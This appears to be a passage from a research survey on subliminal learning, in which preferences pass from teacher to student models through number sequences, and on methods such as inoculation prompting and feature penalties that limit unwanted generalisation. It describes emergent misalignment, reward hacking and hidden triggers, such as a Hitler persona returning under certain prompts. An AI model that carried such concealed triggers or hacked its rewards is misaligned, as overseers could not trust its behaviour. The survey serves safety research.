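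*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several predictors of transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each of four categories, such as colours and cities, and measured how each student's liking for all 30 options changed. Three scores based on entanglement correlated with these changes at between −0.13 and 0.44. The change that the teacher's prompt made to its activations was a better predictor. When the researchers added this change to the original model, the resulting shifts in its preferences correlated with the students' changes at 0.35 to 0.81.

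The entanglement scores did better on data made of single tokens than on two-digit numbers, which are two tokens each in this model. Pairing one output vector for "cat" with one for "23" therefore can't be the whole explanation here.

Entangled output vectors can still matter in other settings. In Madl's experiments, students learned from a teacher's probabilities, but the training ignored one token, the name of a company or other entity that the teacher preferred. The students' probability for that name still rose to 40 percent on average, about 2,500 times its original value. Making the name's output vector perpendicular to those of its entangled neighbours stopped this transfer, while equally large edits in random directions did not. This is good causal evidence, but the case differs from owls and numbers because the neighbours were often related in meaning and the transfer did not need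 a shared starting model.

### A steering vector hidden in the numbers

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a fairly constant direction, much like adding a steering vector. This vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers can do so by learning a similar vector, which makes it talk about cats as well.

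Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. In trained students, restoring the original model's value along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, preferences for those whose vectors steered the original model well also tended to transfer well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. There was no transfer for the four animals whose vectors had no effect on the model's preferences.

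The vector account may not hold for every model. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) found that students of steered teachers learned a direction close to the teacher's steering vector. Students of prompted teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly.

The idea helps explain why the method needs so much data. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a known steering vector and trained a student to recover it. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from 500 number sequences when it had the teacher's full probabilities, but did much worse with tens of thousands of sequences when it had only the numbers themselves.

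The numbers the teacher writes are a noisy sample of its probabilities. Suppose a preference for owls raises the chance of some digit from 10 to 11 percent. This difference reaches twice the standard error after about 3,600 samples. The student has to learn many such differences at once, and long training on the same sample amplifies the noise along with the signal.

### A fragile effect

Whether a preference transfers depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues varied the system prompt and the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many weights the adapter has. The Qwen prompt identified the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, and the ChatGPT prompt identified it as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The table shows how often the student named the wolf after training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, the student named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time.

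| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under the other, so a test with the wrong prompt could miss a strong preference. Much of the effect comes from tokens that appear in both training and testing. When the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained.

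The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, but this does not hold in general, because the digit network learns subliminally without any adapter. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) also found the effect when they trained only the vectors that represent the input tokens. Some models that had not acquired the preference with the standard adapter did so this way.

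Even experiments on the same model can give opposite results. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but when Hadley and Gultepe trained student models on numbers from prompted Llama teachers, the students named the target animal nearly every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain the difference.

### Where the connection comes from

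A model may have learned to associate certain numbers with certain animals. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such learned associations explain the transfer by adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the altered model as both teacher and student. The noise should weaken learned associations and create new accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that accidental associations account for much of the transfer.

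They then compare the teacher to a random network, in which similar preferences need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results don't fit this comparison. Related preferences often changed the numbers in similar ways, and students often acquired a related preference instead of the teacher's own, so a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student prefer green. The teacher's own preference gained the most in only 25 percent of their comparisons, though this is well above the roughly 3 percent expected if the 30 options were ranked at random. The link between colours and numbers may be accidental, but similar colours seem to have partly the same link.

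Researchers can also use the same model to recover the preference from the numbers. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most likely to write a given set of lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal, and one described "a profound love for cats". This worked even with data from which a student failed to learn the preference. The lists therefore contain information about the preference, though people can't see it and a student may not learn it.

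A different model usually can't use that information. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector taken from Qwen made Qwen's numbers easier for Qwen to predict, while the corresponding vector in another model, OLMo, made the same numbers harder for OLMo to predict. Hu and colleagues mention one exception, in which Draganov and others transferred traits between different models using prompts on a broad range of subjects. Transfer through plain numbers is the clearest known case of a link between concepts that share no meaning. The connection between owls and the number 087 lies in the weights that the teacher and student share.

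## Can unwanted links be prevented or undone?

Developers can prevent much of the spread from narrow training and weaken existing links, but no method tested so far reliably removes a link. With several methods, certain prompts can still bring out the unwanted trait, and with one, the trait returned when training went on for longer. Removing the original cause may not be enough, since ChatGPT's goblin habit continued after the personality that started it was removed.

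### Hiding a concept during training

Casademunt and others introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in July 2025. It keeps a model from using an unwanted concept while it learns a task. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, then measure how its activations have changed.
2. Find the main directions of that change. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
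3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing those directions from its activations at a few layers, with the same projection that Nadaf used on persona directions.
4. Stop removing them when training ends.

The small model that scored recklessness from a shared number and a medical one shows why this can work. If a developer sets the shared number to 0 during training, gradient descent can't change its weight, so the weight on the medical number has to rise to 1. When the developer restores the shared number after training, medical prompts score 1 and all others score 0.

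The main drawbacks of CAFT are that someone must recognise the concept's directions beforehand and that the model can't use those directions to learn anything else. Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments whose training data mixed a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous sports advice. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait during training. But they took CAFT's directions from a separate dataset, while the original method takes them from the task data, so the original might do better.

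Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise the unwanted features instead of removing them. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that bad financial advice had misaligned, and selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. They then fine-tuned the original to minimise

task error + λ Σ_k ReLU(z_k − z_k⁰)²,

where z_k is the strength of feature k, z_k⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (For features that protect against misalignment, the difference is reversed.) The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction.

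Without the penalty, 40 percent of answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21 percent with almost no loss of coherence, and a much stronger one cut it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other training data, including code with security holes. On average across six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93 percent, but incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the models gave the bad answers they were trained to give about 4 percent less often.

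In this test, the skill to preserve is giving bad advice. Riché and colleagues point out that such tests favour any method that simply stops training from generalising. But BLOCK-EM outperformed a general penalty on changes to the model's output, so its success isn't only due to blocking generalisation.

All these results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the same layer again, they found new features that could steer misalignment, and penalising those as well kept misalignment lower. The model had probably learned to produce the same behaviour through directions that the penalty didn't cover.

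### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then omits that instruction when people use the model. If the instruction already produces the trait, training has less error to correct, so it does less to make the trait general. In the recklessness example, an instruction that raises the score to 1 leaves no error, so neither weight changes. Without the instruction, every prompt scores 0 again.

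Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

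They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that only mentioned writing code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation lowered the misalignment rates of three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent.

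Inoculation prompting can also stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, on data where reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and all others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue.

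The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour, so this way of choosing an instruction failed. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test on sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made inoculation much less effective.

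Riché and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic used inoculation in their production reinforcement learning and cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. Jose and Stastny found a clear benefit in Llama-3.3-70B, but they cite a replication by Golechha and others that found none in other models. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions work well when a model trains on its own answers, while training on answers from elsewhere can require an instruction that describes the exact misbehaviour.

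### When the trait comes back

Inoculation often ties the unwanted trait to a prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. Khalifa and Khan trained two models with an instruction that described a loophole. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100 percent of the time when given the instruction and almost never otherwise.

The trait can also return under harmless prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model then called itself Hitler in 31 percent of answers to questions that used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. They trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers. With the training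 instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised it to 90 percent in some models, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back. A different training instruction left far fewer triggers, so these results don't show how common the problem is.

The same study changes the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' security-class control, in which users had an innocent reason to request insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the prompt also mentioned preparing a class. The innocent reason had partly confined the misalignment to one context. In GPT-4o, the rate for prompts that mentioned a class was only 0.3 percent.

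Adding good data can hide misalignment in a similar way. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good chat examples worked better, with a rate of 0.41 percent under the same prompt.

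In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie a model's traits to that prompt, including the wanted ones. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model with a different prompt from the one used in training. Rephrasing the inoculation instruction from one example to the next helps wanted traits carry over to other prompts, but it also makes unwanted traits carry over more. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports less leakage on average when only examples with the unwanted trait get the instruction and clean examples get varied neutral prompts.

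In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)*, the trigger was an invented word that users would never type, but prompts without it could still bring out the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting (2026)* offers a possible reason. In Qwen2.5 models, a trait returned more often when a prompt produced activations similar to those in training, and similarity in activations predicted its return better than similarity in wording. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that checking for similar phrases will miss some triggers.

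Suppressing an unwanted behaviour also doesn't guarantee the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely both rejected a user's false claim and gave the correct answer, even though inoculation had seemed promising in earlier tests.

### Adapters instead of prompts

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait without a prompt, by adding the trait's steering vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Chen, Arditi and others recommended this method, called preventative steering, because it preserved scores on a general knowledge test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that it still changed how models refused requests, which a knowledge test can't detect. The size of the change depended on the trait.

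Riché and colleagues use a LoRA adapter instead. They first train it on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task. Afterward, they keep only the second adapter.

The frozen adapter works even for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one experiment, every training answer was French text in a letter-shifting cipher, and the goal was to teach the model to speak French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the original model couldn't write the cipher on request. With the frozen adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it saw no ordinary French words in this training.

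In three experiments where inoculation prompts left unexpected triggers, the basic adapter method added none that the researchers could find. It also suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than the prompts did, but kept less of the wanted one. More flexible versions of the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but brought back some triggers. The results across the nine experiments are too uncertain to say how much better adapters are overall.

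### Creating links and weakening them

Creating a new link seems easier than breaking an old one. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

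The researchers also wrote roughly 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents justified its moral choices by their consequences more often after it learned to cheat. The original model had no such link, and learning to cheat didn't create one without the documents. The two sets of documents may have had different effects because the existing associations differed in strength, but the sets also differed in size and subject.

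In 2026, a single researcher took a more direct approach and trained the base model's own weights while keeping an adapter frozen. To make a model prefer owls whenever it writes in capitals, the researcher first trained an adapter that made the model write in capitals, then froze it. The researcher then alternated between training the base model on answers that expressed a love of owls, with the adapter attached, and training it on normal answers, with the adapter detached.

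After the researcher removed the adapter, the model behaved normally. But a newly trained capitals adapter, a steering vector, and examples in capitals each brought out the owl preference. An instruction to write in capitals had little effect, so the link depended on more than capital letters in the output.

The researcher then linked owls to a misaligned persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using risky financial advice instead of capitals. After fresh training on the financial advice, the model named the owl in 91.7 percent of answers. After training on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, it did so in 64.2 and 74.2 percent. This is further evidence that different kinds of bad advice bring out something shared, but the experiment didn't include insecure code.

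A similar procedure can weaken an existing link. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the base model underneath it to answer non-medical prompts as the original model would. The researcher also trained the base model without the adapter to keep its normal behaviour the same. The table shows the results of later training fresh adapters on bad advice.

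| New training data | Broad misalignment, before | Broad misalignment, after five rounds | Narrow misalignment, before | Narrow misalignment, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

For medical advice, broad misalignment may have fallen partly because the model learned the bad advice less well. The financial and sports results are more convincing, because broad misalignment roughly halved while the models gave bad advice as often as before. The five rounds had used neither dataset. However, the researcher tested the method only on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and didn't check whether it harmed other safety behaviour, and no other group has replicated it.

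### Choosing a concept's place in advance

Another option is to separate a concept before any link forms. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress and reproduce colours, and reserved a direction for red. For examples labelled red, they added the penalty

1 − ⟨z, v⟩,

where z is the activation, scaled to length 1, and v is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when the two point the same way. A second penalty kept the activations of different colours apart. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples needed a label.

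Removing the red direction while the network ran raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28, about the same as guessing medium grey. The other test colours didn't change. Permanently deleting the dimension raised the error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, its opposite, probably because cyan used the same dimension. The researchers then trained networks with an extra penalty that pushed everything else out of the red dimension. In the best of these networks, deletion raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan unchanged.

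These figures come from the most selective of 60 networks for each design, and the results of deletion varied considerably. The task is also unusually easy, because a colour is only three numbers and the networks had four or five dimensions to store it in. They could therefore store it without superposition, which a language model needs. Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tested anchoring in a language model, but selective gradient masking, which reserves part of a network for one subject, has worked in small ones.

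### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a developer must know beforehand and what the model may lose.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Possible loss | Does the link return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions of the unwanted concept | Skills that use those directions | Unclear |
| Feature penalty | Features that cause the behaviour | Coherence, if the penalty is strong | Yes, with longer training |
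| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that brings out the trait | Some wanted traits | Often, under related prompts |
| Inoculation adapter | Examples of the trait | More of the wanted trait | Few triggers found, further training untested |
| Training under a frozen adapter | An adapter that brings out the trait | Unknown | Partly, after new harmful training |
| Concept anchoring | The concept itself and a few labels | Little in colour networks | Untested |

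Using toxic features to filter the training data, or projecting out a persona, requires first finding the right directions in the model. Adding good data requires less knowledge of the model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models (2025)* reports that adding as little as 5 percent carefully selected safety data reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned its narrow task. But the model can still be misaligned under certain prompts, so a low rate of misalignment on ordinary questions doesn't prove that the added data worked.

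The last column matters most for openly available models, because anyone can train them further. The evidence in that column is limited. Training under a frozen adapter reduced the spread from new harmful data, but the researcher didn't test training designed to restore the link.

### Links worth keeping

Some links between concepts are useful. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training Anthropic's model Claude to give good advice in ethically ambiguous situations also made it less likely to misbehave when acting as an agent. Good conduct can spread from narrow data much as bad conduct does, and a method that stopped all such spread would lose this benefit. In Riché and colleagues' comparison, the method that kept a model's general behaviour close to the original had the worst results overall, because it also limited wanted traits that were supposed to generalise.

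Beneficial links may be fragile too. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and others at OpenAI, who trained models on documents about well-behaved AI. The models did better on tests that resembled the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training in reasoning.
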